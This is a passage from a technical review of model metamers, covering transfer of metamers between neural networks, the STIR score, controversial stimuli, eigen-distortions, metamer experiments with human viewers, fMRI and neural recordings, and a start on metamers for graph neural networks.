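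Twelve people looked at a central point while images appeared for a tenth of a second at various distances from it. Two tasks tested whether they could tell the images apart. In one, they saw three images in succession and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw one image at the centre and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it.

People could tell the standard network's images from the originals almost perfectly at every distance, but they were near chance at telling two of these images apart. This is the pattern expected of noise. For the robust network's images, performance fell with distance and approached chance slightly beyond 30 degrees. Performance on texforms followed a similar curve.

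Harrington and Deza conclude that robust networks capture something of what peripheral vision computes. The similar curves are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Harrington and Deza had adjusted the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust images, according to a program that estimates visual similarity. People also see all fine detail less well at 30 degrees. The experiment did not include blurred photographs with a similar amount of distortion, which would have shown whether the curve is specific to texture-like changes.

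They also conjecture how people become robust without adversarial training. As people look around, they see the same object both sharply at the centre of vision and scrambled at the edge, and learning to recognise both versions could have a similar effect. The experiment compared trained networks with adults, so it did not test this conjecture.

### Possible causes

Feather and colleagues think that something about adversarial training other than the robustness it produces makes metamers more recognisable, but they do not know what. Other networks also recognise these metamers better, which suggests that the training removes idiosyncratic invariances. One possible explanation is that standard networks rely too heavily on very fine detail, which the low-pass filter limits directly. But adding a smoothness penalty to the search helped less than adversarial training did, so suppressing fine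 detail in the image does not account for the whole effect.

The effect of adversarial training may also depend on the network's design. Lukas and colleagues generated images that each matched several adversarially trained transformers at once. These images looked natural, but other networks recognised them poorly. Images matched to adversarially trained convolutional networks, however, remained recognisable to other networks.

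To explain the remaining failures, Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may build up invariances differently from these networks. It could keep the word and the speaker's identity as separate parts of one representation, and use only the first part to recognise the word. Two speakers saying "dog" would then produce the same answer but different activations, so fewer inputs would be metamers. Training a network on several tasks at once might encourage this kind of representation, since a network that also has to identify the speaker cannot discard information about the voice.

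Another suggestion is to use generative models, which estimate how probable an input is for a given category. A classifier only selects the category that fits best, so it can label a noise pattern a dog with high confidence. Ideally, a generative model would give that pattern a very low probability as a picture of a dog. Small-scale studies had found that generative training made networks more human-like, but in 2023 Feather and colleagues knew of no way to build a generative model that could recognise objects as well as people do.

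## Testing one model's metamers on other models

When people see only noise in a network's metamer, the cause could be an invariance shared by all networks trained to name objects or a quirk of the network that produced it. Researchers can tell which by testing the metamer on other models. Transfer is the degree to which those models also treat the metamer as equivalent to its target.

### Why transfer has a direction

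Suppose an input consists of three numbers, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. A narrow model computes only *x*₁ + *x*₂. A broad model computes the same sum and also keeps *x*₃.

| Input | Role | Broad model's output | Narrow model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Target | (2, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0, 1) | Metamer made with the broad model | (2, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0, 5) | Metamer made with the narrow model | (2, 5) | 2 |

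Every metamer of the broad model is also a metamer of the narrow one, but a metamer of the narrow model is a metamer of the broad one only when *x*₃ equals 1. This is because the broad model's null space, which contains only the multiples of (1, −1, 0), lies inside the narrow model's null space, which also contains (0, 0, 1). If neither of two models' null spaces contains the other, metamers can fail to transfer in both directions.

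Representing other models' metamers alike does not in itself make a model better. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) give the extreme case of a model that produces the same output for every input. It has every invariance that any other model has, plus some that the others lack.

### Other networks fail where people fail

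In their 2023 study, Feather and colleagues generated metamers from each network and gave them to all the other networks for the same sense. They then averaged how often the other networks named the target's category. For the standard ResNet50, they averaged over 28 other image networks.

These networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of the standard ResNet50, and did little better with those from self-supervised networks. They recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks significantly more often. The low-pass filter also improved transfer, but only at intermediate stages. Speech networks showed a similar pattern, although metamers from the standard speech network transferred better than those from its image counterpart. Feather and colleagues suggest this is because all the speech networks start from the same model of the cochlea.

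They then compared how well people and other networks recognized metamers from 219 stages of image models and 144 stages of speech models. Across stages, people's average recognition correlated strongly with the other networks' average, for both images and speech.

Other networks and people fail to recognise metamers from the same stages of a model. If training on a task gave every network the same strange invariances, the other networks would recognise these metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of a model's invariances are idiosyncratic, meaning that other models and people do not share them. Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for other networks to recognise, so it evidently removes some of these invariances without replacing them with new idiosyncratic ones.

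The correlation is less informative than its strength suggests because it pools early and late stages. Metamers from early stages look like photographs and most from late stages look like noise, which alone would produce a strong correlation. The correlation therefore does not show that networks and people agree about individual images or about stages of similar depth. But the argument for idiosyncratic invariances depends only on networks and people both failing to recognize late-stage metamers.

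People may have idiosyncratic invariances too. Nobody can test this directly, because the search for metamers requires access to a system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design reduced these invariances in networks, so a recognition system need not have so many. Such invariances are therefore avoidable, but human vision may still have them. Because of the correlation, researchers can screen a new model's metamers with other networks before recruiting people.

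### Measuring shared invariances with STIR

Nanda and colleagues turned transfer into a score called STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations). To test whether model *B* shares the invariances of model *A*, they take a batch of images *X* and use *A* to make a metamer of each, starting from random pixels. These metamers form a second batch, *X′*. The score is

STIR(*B* | *A*) = average of *S*(*B*(*X*), *B*(*X′*)),

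where *B*(*X*) is the set of *B*'s activations for the images, *B*(*X′*) is the set for the metamers, and the average is over repeated batches. For *S* they use linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares how two sets of activations arrange the same list of items relative to each other. It runs from 0 to 1.

Researchers normally use CKA to compare *A*(*X*) with *B*(*X*), the responses of two networks to the same ordinary images. This can show that the networks arrange those images similarly, but not what either network ignores. The table compares both uses for pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two networks with the same kind of training differ only in their random starting weights, and the table gives their results for both directions.

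| Metamers made with | Tested on | STIR | Same label from both networks | Ordinary CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.61, 0.56 | 52%, 35% | 0.97 |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 0.93, 0.94 | 89%, 90% | 0.94 |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 0.51 | 56% | 0.54 |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.41 | 14% | 0.54 |

Two standard networks with the same design and training data are almost identical by ordinary CKA, but they share far fewer invariances than that score suggests. Some idiosyncratic invariances must therefore come from chance differences between training runs. The last two rows show that the robust network's metamers transfer to the standard network better than the standard network's metamers transfer to the robust one. This difference is much clearer in the labels than in STIR.

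STIR tended to fall at later layers in standard networks but stayed high throughout adversarially trained ones. Nanda and colleagues also trained ResNet18 with three adversarial training methods that gave similar accuracy and robustness. Networks trained by different methods shared invariances only moderately, with STIR scores around 0.5, so networks with similar robustness can evidently learn different invariances.

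Even the scores above 0.9 apply only to the metamers that an ordinary search finds. Nanda and colleagues also ran a worst-case search, which favors images that match the target in *A* but differ from it in *B*. With this search, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair in the table, including the two adversarially trained networks.

CKA is also a loose test of whether activations match, because it ignores rotations and changes of overall scale. If *B*'s activations for the metamers were all half those for the targets, STIR would be 1 even though no metamer matched. CKA cannot score the constant model, because it first subtracts the average activation, which makes the score zero divided by zero. The label comparison is therefore a useful check.

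### One image for several networks

Lukas and colleagues tried to avoid idiosyncratic invariances with their ensemble metamers, for which the search works on several networks in turn.

Two linear models show how correcting an input for each model in turn can work. The first computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the second *x*₂ + *x*₃, so both output 2 for the target (1, 1, 1). Starting from (0, 0, 0), the smallest change that makes the first model output 2 gives (1, 1, 0). The smallest change that then makes the second model output 2 gives (1, 1.5, 0.5), which raises the first model's output to 2.5. Each correction disturbs the previous one, but by less each time, and the input approaches (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), where both models output 2. An input that matches the target in both models can still vary in one direction, compared with two for either model alone.

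Lukas and colleagues matched stages 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the way through each network. Their convolutional ensemble combined ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNet18, and their transformer ensemble combined DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B and XCiT-S. They also built ensembles of adversarially trained networks of both types.

Other networks could still recognise late-stage metamers from both convolutional ensembles, but recognised those from both transformer ensembles poorly. Of the transformer metamers, only those from adversarially trained networks looked natural. Lukas and colleagues report average accuracies of 48 per cent for early stages, 55 per cent for middle stages and 42 per cent for late stages. In most previous experiments, accuracy on late-stage metamers was below 20 per cent.

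The low score for early stages is odd because early-stage metamers should be the closest to their targets. Something other than strange invariances probably lowers the score, perhaps leftover noise that makes the metamers harder for the other networks to recognise.

Lukas and colleagues also rated the images with nine automatic measures of noise, naturalness and similarity to the original, but they did not test people. They suggest that transformers preserve overall texture while losing the fine details that other networks need, but the experiment does not isolate this cause. The convolutional ensemble also spans very different designs, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, so its members may share fewer quirks than the four transformers do.

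### Transfer between families of brain models

Ono and colleagues studied transfer on a much larger scale, using 1,280 models that predict a person's brain-scan responses to photographs from weighted sums of a pretrained image network's features. They fitted one model for each combination of 80 networks, eight people and two visual areas, V1 and V4. They grouped the networks by design into 15 families, such as VGG, ResNet and MobileNet.

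They then made 9,000 family-constrained metamers. Each is a single image that nearly preserves the responses predicted by every model in one family for a given person and area. The researchers also ran the other families' models on each image and measured how far their predictions moved from those for the target. The transfer score *T* is minus this error. A score of 0 means the predictions are identical, and −1 means they differ as much as those for two unrelated photographs. The average score was −0.09 within a family and −0.41 between families.

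For families *F* and *G*, *T*(*F*, *G*) is the score of *F*'s metamers on *G*'s models. Ono and colleagues split each pair of scores into two parts:

- The symmetric part, *S* = [*T*(*F*, *G*) + *T*(*G*, *F*)] / 2, shows how well transfer works on average.
- The antisymmetric part, *A* = [*T*(*F*, *G*) − *T*(*G*, *F*)] / 2, shows how lopsided it is.

If *F*'s metamers score −0.2 on *G* and *G*'s metamers score −0.6 on *F*, then *S* is −0.4. *A* is 0.2 from *F* to *G* and −0.2 from *G* to *F*.

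Lopsided transfer could depend on the particular pair, or some families could simply be better at producing metamers that transfer than at accepting those of others. To separate these effects, Ono and colleagues fitted

*T*(*F*, *G*) = *μ* + *r*(*F*) + *c*(*G*) + *R*(*F*, *G*).

Here *μ* is the average score between families, *r* is how well a family's metamers generally work on other families, *c* is how well other families' metamers generally work on it, and *R* is the part specific to the pair. A family's role is *q* = (*r* − *c*)/2, and the predicted *A* from *F* to *G* is *q*(*F*) − *q*(*G*). For one person's V4, *q* was 0.091 for VGG and −0.082 for MobileNet, which predicts an *A* of 0.173 from VGG to MobileNet. VGG therefore behaves like the broad linear model, in that its metamers tend to work on the other families but theirs tend to fail on VGG.

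These roles account for 90.7 per cent of the antisymmetric part, measured by squared size. The pair-specific effects are small but repeatable. When Ono and colleagues predicted transfer for targets they had not used in the fit, adding these effects reduced the mean squared error by 6.4 per cent, from 0.0601 to 0.0562. The error fell in all 12 conditions they tested.

A family's role may not reflect what its networks represent. Families contained 1 to 15 networks, and every search ran for 800 steps. VGG has eight networks and MobileNet has three, so VGG's metamers had to satisfy more constraints. This could partly explain why they transfer better. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that unequal constraints and optimisation difficulty may contribute to the roles.

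The pattern of transfer was similar when models fitted to different people evaluated the same metamers, with an average correlation of 0.86. The correlation was higher, at 0.92, when the researchers compared the networks' features directly, without the weights fitted to brain data, so much of the agreement between people comes from the image networks that all the models share. The shared networks don't explain all of it, because a correlation of 0.78 remained after the researchers removed what the features could predict, compared with about zero for random weights. All these scores are based on predicted responses, not responses recorded while people looked at the metamers.

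### Searching for disagreement

A metamer has to preserve one model's response, and any disagreement with another model is a by-product. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, instead searched for images that two models classify differently. To find an image that model *A* calls a 7 and model *B* calls a 3, they start from noise and maximise the smallest of four numbers:

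min { *p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7) }.

Here *p*_A(7) is the probability *A* assigns to a 7 being present. If *A* gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while *B* gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 7, the score is 0.7, just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues treated as sufficient.

When two models classify an image differently, people cannot agree with both, so their answer is evidence against at least one model. An unrecognisable metamer is evidence against only the model that produced it. Searching for images that models disagree about also requires no correct label in advance, unlike making adversarial examples, where researchers assume that a small change leaves the correct label the same.

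Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digits using 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present. When both models in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, the controversial images usually looked meaningless, which was evidence against both models. A generative model predicted people's ratings best overall. In tests on 60 people with small photographs from CIFAR-10, a model that combined generative and ordinary training did best.

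Small-scale results like these encouraged the hope that generative training would improve metamers. But no model predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. The generative digit models were also worse than ordinary classifiers at predicting responses to ordinary digits. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks.

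Controversial images are most useful when models perform about equally well on ordinary ones. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six VGG-16 networks with people's judgements of how different two faces looked. With an ordinary, systematically chosen set of faces, all six came close to the best score that the variation between people allowed. With controversial faces, one network matched people's judgements significantly better than the other five. It had been trained to recover the settings of the computer model that generated the faces.

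How well a model appears to agree with people also depends on which models the test pictures were designed for. On pictures designed to make them disagree with each other, the four robust classifiers of Reznik and colleagues agreed with people only about half the time, even when all ten people who saw a picture gave the same answer. On pictures designed for other pairs of models, they agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues connect this with the idiosyncratic invariances of metamers. A test made for other models can miss a new model's faults, which is a reason to generate new images for each model tested.

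### Comparing sensitivity to small changes

Two models can agree about every label but differ in how strongly they respond to small changes in a photograph. A small change **ε** alters the activations by about **Jε**, where **J** is the Jacobian, so a model's sensitivity is

*d*(**ε**) = ‖**Jε**‖ = √(**ε**ᵀ**J**ᵀ**Jε**).

If the activations carry equal, independent Gaussian noise, **J**ᵀ**J** is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well an ideal observer could detect each small change to the input. Its eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the changes that the model predicts people will notice most and least. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is one of the free directions that lead to metamers.

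Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. They added each change, or eigen-distortion, to a photograph at different strengths and measured the threshold at which people could pick out the distorted version 75 per cent of the time. A good model should produce a large gap between the thresholds for the distortions it predicts to be least and most noticeable.

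Early layers of VGG16 predicted people's thresholds for detecting distortions better than deep layers did. The distortions that a layer predicted to be least noticeable were generally easier for people to see when the layer was deeper. Late-stage metamers that people cannot recognise show the same mismatch on a larger scale.

The same test separated two models that had been trained to predict people's ratings of distorted images. One was a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, and the other was a simple model of the lateral geniculate nucleus with 12 parameters. On new ratings, their correlations with people were similar, at 0.86 and 0.82 respectively, but the simple model's eigen-distortions matched people's sensitivity much better.

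Eigen-distortions cannot distinguish two models that have the same extremes but differ in between, and they require two distortions for every model. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, choose just two distortions for a whole set of models. For a given photograph, they look for the pair **ε**₁ and **ε**₂ that maximises the variance across models of

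log [ *d*(**ε**₁) / *d*(**ε**₂) ].

Suppose one model has a sensitivity of 4 to **ε**₁ and 1 to **ε**₂, and another has the reverse. Their log ratios are 1.39 and −1.39. Scaling all of a model's activations by the same factor doesn't change its ratio. A person who needs four times as much **ε**₂ as **ε**₁ to notice the distortion has the same ratio as the first model. Experimenters could discard the models whose ratios are furthest from people's, compute a new pair of distortions for the rest, and repeat.

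Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues applied the method to several layers of AlexNet and ResNet50. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. When they added versions trained to rely less on texture, the distortions still separated the AlexNets from the ResNet50s. When they added adversarially trained versions instead, the distortions separated the standard networks from the adversarially trained ones. Most layers of the standard networks responded more to unstructured noise, and most layers of the adversarially trained networks to smooth changes of colour and to shading around edges. This fits the recognition results, in which reducing texture bias hardly changed people's recognition of metamers but adversarial training improved it.

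Principal distortions need no labels and can compare any stages, whereas the controversial images of Golan and colleagues require models that choose among the same categories. But principal distortions describe only small changes around one photograph. Two networks could respond identically to every small change in a picture of a dog and still disagree about a very different image, such as a noise pattern. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues also did not measure people's thresholds for their distortions, so their results show how the networks differ but not which is closer to human vision.

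## Applying the method to people and brains

The search requires a system's internal responses to compute the loss, and its sensitivity to every input value to compute the gradient. Researchers can't read either out of a person. Even if they could score how much someone's responses to a picture and the target differed, finding the gradient by trial would mean changing one pixel value at a time. With 150,528 values and one presentation a second, a single step would take about 42 hours, and a search takes thousands of steps.

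Researchers have worked around this in several ways. Some use people's answers to guide a search along a few chosen directions. Others measure brain responses to inputs that a model represents alike, or fit a network to recorded neurons and run the search on that network instead.

### Letting people's answers steer the search

*MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration; Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) uses a network, Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet50, only to choose how to change a photograph. People's answers determine how far the change can go.

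Kamao and colleagues computed Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs at an early, a middle and a late layer. Even the smallest matrix has 64 by 64 entries, far too many to test one by one. They therefore used independent component analysis to find combinations of entries that vary independently from one photograph to the next, and kept the three per layer that explained the most variation. Each of these nine components can go up or down, which gives 18 directions.

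1. Take a photograph and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until one component has changed by an amount *t* and the others have stayed the same.
2. Show the original and the altered version in random order, then one of them again, each for a fifth of a second. The person reports which one was repeated.
3. Reduce *t* for that direction after two correct answers in a row, and increase it after one mistake.

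If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the chance of two correct answers in a row is *p*². The procedure settles where this equals one half, so *p* is about 0.707. The final threshold is the value of *t* at which a curve fitted to all the answers reaches 70.7 per cent correct.

Eight people each completed 1,350 trials, with the images 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the centre of gaze. An eye tracker checked where they were looking. The table gives the average thresholds, in standard deviations of each component across the 1,000 photographs.

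| Layer | 4 degrees | 8 degrees | 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

People needed much larger changes at the early layer to notice a difference. The network responds to even a slight change in any of these directions, so a high human threshold means that the network responds to something people miss. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early features are less well aligned with human vision than its later ones.

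The difference is smaller than the raw numbers suggest. None of the 1,000 photographs can lie more than about 32 standard deviations from their average, so the early-layer thresholds are beyond every photograph in the set. Because the layers' scales might not be comparable, Kamao and colleagues also measured how much the images at threshold differed from the originals, using the contrast of the difference image and three programs that estimate visual similarity. By all four measures, the early-layer images differed most.

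Berardino and colleagues' eigen-distortions had suggested the opposite for VGG16. The networks differ, and eigen-distortions are specific to one photograph, whereas MAME takes its directions from many. Kamao and colleagues acknowledge that such general directions may suit early vision less well if its sensitivity depends more on the particular image.

MAME also cannot find the strange invariances that make a network's metamers unrecognisable, because it only changes things that the network responds to. Its thresholds do not mark the edge of the human matching set either, because someone who scores 70.7 per cent by noticing the change on some trials and guessing on the rest still notices it on about 41 per cent of all trials.

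### Judging a remembered scene

*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* uses people's eye movements as well as their answers. A viewer looks freely at a scene until their eyes have rested on a set number of places, from one to ten. The screen then goes blank for five seconds while a diffusion model generates a new version from features of the small patches the viewer looked at and of a blurred copy of the whole scene. Either the new version or the original then appears for a fifth of a second, and the viewer answers "same" or "different".

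In a test with 300 scenes, 45 people answered "same" to 29.4 per cent of the generated versions. Another 12 people answered "same" to 27.7 per cent of versions based on randomly chosen patches. The difference was not significant (P = 0.24).

DreamSim, a program trained on people's judgements of how similar images look, was the best predictor of a "same" answer. People also answered "same" more often when the generated scene and the original had a similar depth layout, or produced similar activations at early, middle and late layers of an AlexNet trained on blurred images. They did so too when the generated scene had stronger texture than the original. Pixel-by-pixel similarity made no difference.

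The selected features together explained only 3.9 per cent of the variation in the answers. Some of the rest is unavoidable noise, because the model made each version for one viewer, who judged it once. Even so, the ranking of features is weak evidence about what people remember.

In a follow-up with ten new viewers, versions made from both the blurred copy and the patches were called "same" 54.5 per cent of the time, up from 29.4 per cent, although the model had not changed. The follow-up also included versions made from the blurred copy alone, which viewers called "same" 45.8 per cent of the time, and versions made from the patches alone, which they called "same" only 8.4 per cent of the time. The researchers think the patch-only versions were so easy to reject that viewers became more willing to accept the others. A "same" answer therefore depends on how willing people are to give it,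 as well as on whether the two scenes match in memory. The task in MAME largely avoids this problem because one of its two answers is always correct.

### Sounds matched under a model

Brain recordings can test whether inputs that match in a model also produce matching responses in a particular part of the brain, even when people can easily tell the inputs apart. *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* (Norman-Haignere and McDermott, 2018) did this for a standard model of hearing. The model first computes a cochleagram, then applies filters that respond to different rates of change over time and to different patterns across frequency.

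They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel contains many neurons, and the signal is too slow to follow a sound from moment to moment. Norman-Haignere and McDermott therefore treated a voxel's response as a weighted sum of time-averaged filter outputs:

*v* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*a*ₙ.

Here *a*₁ is the average output of the first filter and *z*₁ is its weight in that voxel. If two sounds have the same averages, they must produce the same *v*, whatever the weights, so one synthetic sound can test every voxel at once without any estimate of the weights. The synthesis started from noise and matched the whole distribution of each filter's output over time, so the averages still match after any function is applied to each output separately.

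The experiment used 36 ten-second recordings, including speech and music, and four synthetic versions of each. One version matched the original recording on all of the model's features, and the other three matched it on only some of them. Many of the synthetic sounds were obviously unnatural, because the averages do not preserve words or melodies.

Norman-Haignere and McDermott divided the squared difference between responses to the natural and synthetic sounds by the value expected if the two sets of responses were unrelated. The resulting error is 0 when the responses are identical and 1 when they have no correspondence. They chose this measure over correlation, which ignores overall differences in response strength.

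| Example voxel | Natural and synthetic | Same sounds measured twice |
|---|---|---|
| Primary auditory cortex | 0.101 | 0.094 |
| Outside it | 0.729 | 0.082 |

Measurement noise accounts for nearly all of the error in the primary voxel but only a small part in the other. After correction for noise, errors were close to 0 in much of primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area for hearing, and approached 1 in some distant voxels. Errors rose with distance from primary cortex in both hemispheres of all eight people the researchers mapped individually. Sounds that matched only the cochleagram's averages produced clearly different responses even in primary cortex. Errors there came close to 0 only when the synthetic sounds matched both the changes over time and the patterns across frequency.

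The same filters also predicted responses to natural sounds fairly well outside primary cortex, so the usual prediction test largely hid this difference between regions. Responses to the synthetic sounds show that the test overstated how well the model describes nonprimary cortex, because the model's features occur together with other features in natural sounds.

Responses selective for speech and music showed the largest failures, with errors of 0.45 and 0.55. They were mostly weaker for synthetic sounds, but synthetic music still produced a larger "music" response than other synthetic sounds. The filters therefore seem to explain part of this selectivity.

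A large error rules out the model for that voxel, since at least some neurons in it must respond differently to the two sounds. A small error is less conclusive. Suppose a voxel contains two neurons, whose responses are 10 and 2 to a natural sound and 2 and 10 to its synthetic version. The total is 12 both times, even though each neuron responds differently to the two sounds. In recordings from single neurons in animals, filters of this kind have not fully explained responses in primary auditory cortex. Norman-Haignere and McDermott found that several alternative filter banks gave matching outputs for their sounds, so the small errors are not evidence for one filter bank over the others.

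The chain argument from colour vision gives another reason for caution. A later stage cannot recover a difference that an earlier one has lost, so if the outer regions receive their input through primary cortex, the two sounds cannot be true metamers in primary cortex. The difference must survive there in something the scanner averages away, such as the timing of responses or which neurons respond.

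*Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* repeated the comparison in ferrets. Example voxels inside and outside primary auditory cortex had errors of 0.084 and 0.13 in ferrets, compared with 0.080 and 0.67 in people. The method therefore does not produce a large error outside primary cortex in every species.

### Textures in V1 and V2

Researchers have used recordings from single neurons, which avoid the averaging within a voxel, to test Portilla and Simoncelli's texture statistics in visual areas V1 and V2. The experiments on peripheral vision had given only indirect evidence for V2, by comparing people's critical scaling with the size of receptive fields.

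One test compares synthetic textures with noise images that have the same amount of contrast at each scale and orientation but lack the textures' higher-order statistics, such as correlations between filter magnitudes. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* reports that V1 neurons respond equally to both on average, but V2 neurons respond more strongly to the textures. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* describes a similar preference in V4. A model that keeps only contrast at each scale and orientation therefore fails to explain V2 responses. It may also fail in V1, because equal averages can hide differences between individual neurons, as in the voxel example.

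In *Selectivity and tolerance for visual texture in macaque V2* (2016), Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues tested images that match on the full set of statistics. They synthesised 15 samples from each of 15 texture photographs, starting from different noise each time. Samples from the same photograph form a "family" and look alike to people, although their details are in different places. The team recorded from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons in 13 anaesthetised macaques, showing each of the 225 images 20 times.

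Ziemba and colleagues divided the variance of each neuron's firing between families by its variance between samples of the same family. This ratio would be extremely large for a neuron that responded only to the statistics, because it would fire equally to every sample in a family. The ratio averaged 0.4 in V1 and 0.63 in V2, so V2 neurons were more tolerant of changes in detail, but a typical V2 neuron still varied more within families than between them.

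Ziemba and colleagues then tried to identify the images from the combined responses of up to 100 neurons, choosing among 15 options. V1 was better for identifying the exact sample and V2 for identifying the family. Differences in the higher-order statistics also predicted which pairs of families V2 separated better than V1 did, with a correlation of 0.61. But even from V2 responses, the sample was easier to identify than the family, so the V2 neurons had not discarded the differences between samples.

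This doesn't refute the idea that V2 averages texture statistics, because the inputs to individual neurons were not fully matched. The images were 4 degrees across, while most receptive fields were less than 2. The statistics were equal only over the whole image, so the part inside a receptive field could differ from sample to sample. Larger receptive fields would reduce these differences, so V2 could seem more tolerant than V1 just because its receptive fields are larger. Ziemba and colleagues checked this by comparing groups of neurons with similar receptive-field sizes, and V2 was still better at identifying texture families. A stricter test of invariance would match the statistics within each neuron's own receptive field.

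### Images synthesised for recorded neurons

Cobos, Muhammad and colleagues (2022), in *It takes neurons to understand neurons*, trained a network on recorded neural activity, whereas researchers in the sound and texture experiments chose their model in advance. They recorded about 8,200 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice, using a microscope that detects a fluorescent signal of neural activity. The mice saw 5,000 photographs once each, and the network learned to predict every neuron's response. Such a network is often called a digital twin. On new photographs, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the recorded responses.

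Researchers cannot compute a gradient through the brain, so they compute it through a network that predicts the brain's responses. Cobos and colleagues used the recorded responses to a new photograph, averaged over 40 presentations, as the target. Starting from a blank image, they ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent to bring the network's predicted responses close to the recorded ones. They blurred the gradient at each step to suppress fine noise, and this blurring acts as a prior.

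Cobos and colleagues then showed the images to mice, usually the next day. This is a stronger test than Ono and colleagues could make with models fitted to human brain scans, since they tested the metamers only on other models. Cobos and colleagues also compared their method with five others, including a network trained to predict the photograph's pixels directly from the responses.

| Image shown | Correlation with the photograph's pixels | Correlation with the neural response to the photograph |
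|---|---|---|
| The photograph again | 1 | 0.908 |
| Synthesised through the fitted network | 0.549 | 0.609 |
| Predicted directly from the responses | 0.607 | 0.505 |

The directly predicted images were closer to the photographs pixel by pixel, but the synthesised ones produced neural responses more similar to those the photographs produced. The fitted network had therefore learned something about which differences affect these neurons' responses. The synthesised images' advantage was not significant for handwritten digits, where the correlations were 0.764 and 0.730.

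Cobos and colleagues call their images metamers, but the neurons clearly distinguished them from the photographs. The similarity between responses to the two was 0.609, well below the 0.908 for repeats of the same image, where only noise differs. In one session they showed a mouse images made from another mouse's responses. The correlation was 0.58, halfway between the 0.27 for unrelated photographs and the 0.89 for repeats.

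The imperfect fit of the network probably explains much of the gap. The network also used images of only 36 by 64 pixels, so the synthesised images lacked fine detail. Cobos and colleagues returned to the same part of the brain the next day but did not match individual neurons between sessions. The result is therefore more general, because it does not depend on one exact set of neurons, but how closely the original neurons would have matched is unknown.

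Even a correlation of 0.9 would not have shown that the mouse's visual system treats two images as the same. Correlation ignores the overall strength of the activity, and Cobos and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over half a second, which removes its timing. They also recorded from only part of the visual cortex, so other neurons could still respond differently to the two images.

More recently, an overlapping group used digital twins to look for the invariances of single neurons in mouse V1 (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*). According to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, they found neurons whose receptive fields have two parts, which allow the brain to process texture and spatial arrangement separately. An invariance of one neuron is a much weaker property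 than a match across thousands, because a change that doesn't affect one neuron's response may still affect its neighbours' responses.

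## Applying the method to graphs and text

The searches for images and sounds take thousands of tiny steps, which text and graphs do not allow. The next word in a sentence can be "cat" or "dog" but nothing in between, and two points in a graph are either linked or not. A gradient still exists, but it describes small changes that cannot be made to a real input.

Researchers can search for metamers of graphs and text in two ways. They can search over continuous values and convert them to a discrete input each time they run the model, or they can try substitutions one at a time and run the model to check each one.

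### Searching over features that are on or off

A graph consists of nodes linked by edges, and each node usually has a list of features. In Cora, a standard test set, the nodes are research papers, the edges are citations, and each of 1,433 features records whether a paper contains a particular word. A graph neural network predicts the subject of each paper. At every layer, it updates a node's activations using those of the nodes linked to it.

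In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Wei Xu and colleagues start from random features and reduce the squared relative error at a chosen layer. They give each feature a continuous strength between 0 and 1. To run the network, they switch on the strongest features and switch off the rest, with about the same proportion on as in the target. A small change in strength rarely alters which features are on, so the true gradient is almost always zero. They therefore use the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the network had received the strengths themselves:

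*X′* = *P* + stop(*H* − *P*).

*P* contains the strengths, *H* contains the on-off features, and "stop" marks a part that the gradient calculation treats as constant. The network receives exactly *H*, but the gradient passes to *P*. Like the altered ReLU derivative in the image searches, this affects only the direction of the search steps and cannot make a bad match look good.

For example, suppose a unit computes *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ + 2*x*₄ and exactly two of the four features are on. The target (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 4. While the error is −1, each step adds 0.05 times the weights to the strengths.

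| Step | Strengths | Features | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60, 0.55, 0.20, 0.52 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.35, 0.62 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.50, 0.72 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 |

The first step changes the strengths but not the features. The second step replaces the first feature with the fourth, which gives a metamer that shares no active features with the target. Xu and colleagues search over edges instead by giving a strength to every pair of nodes.

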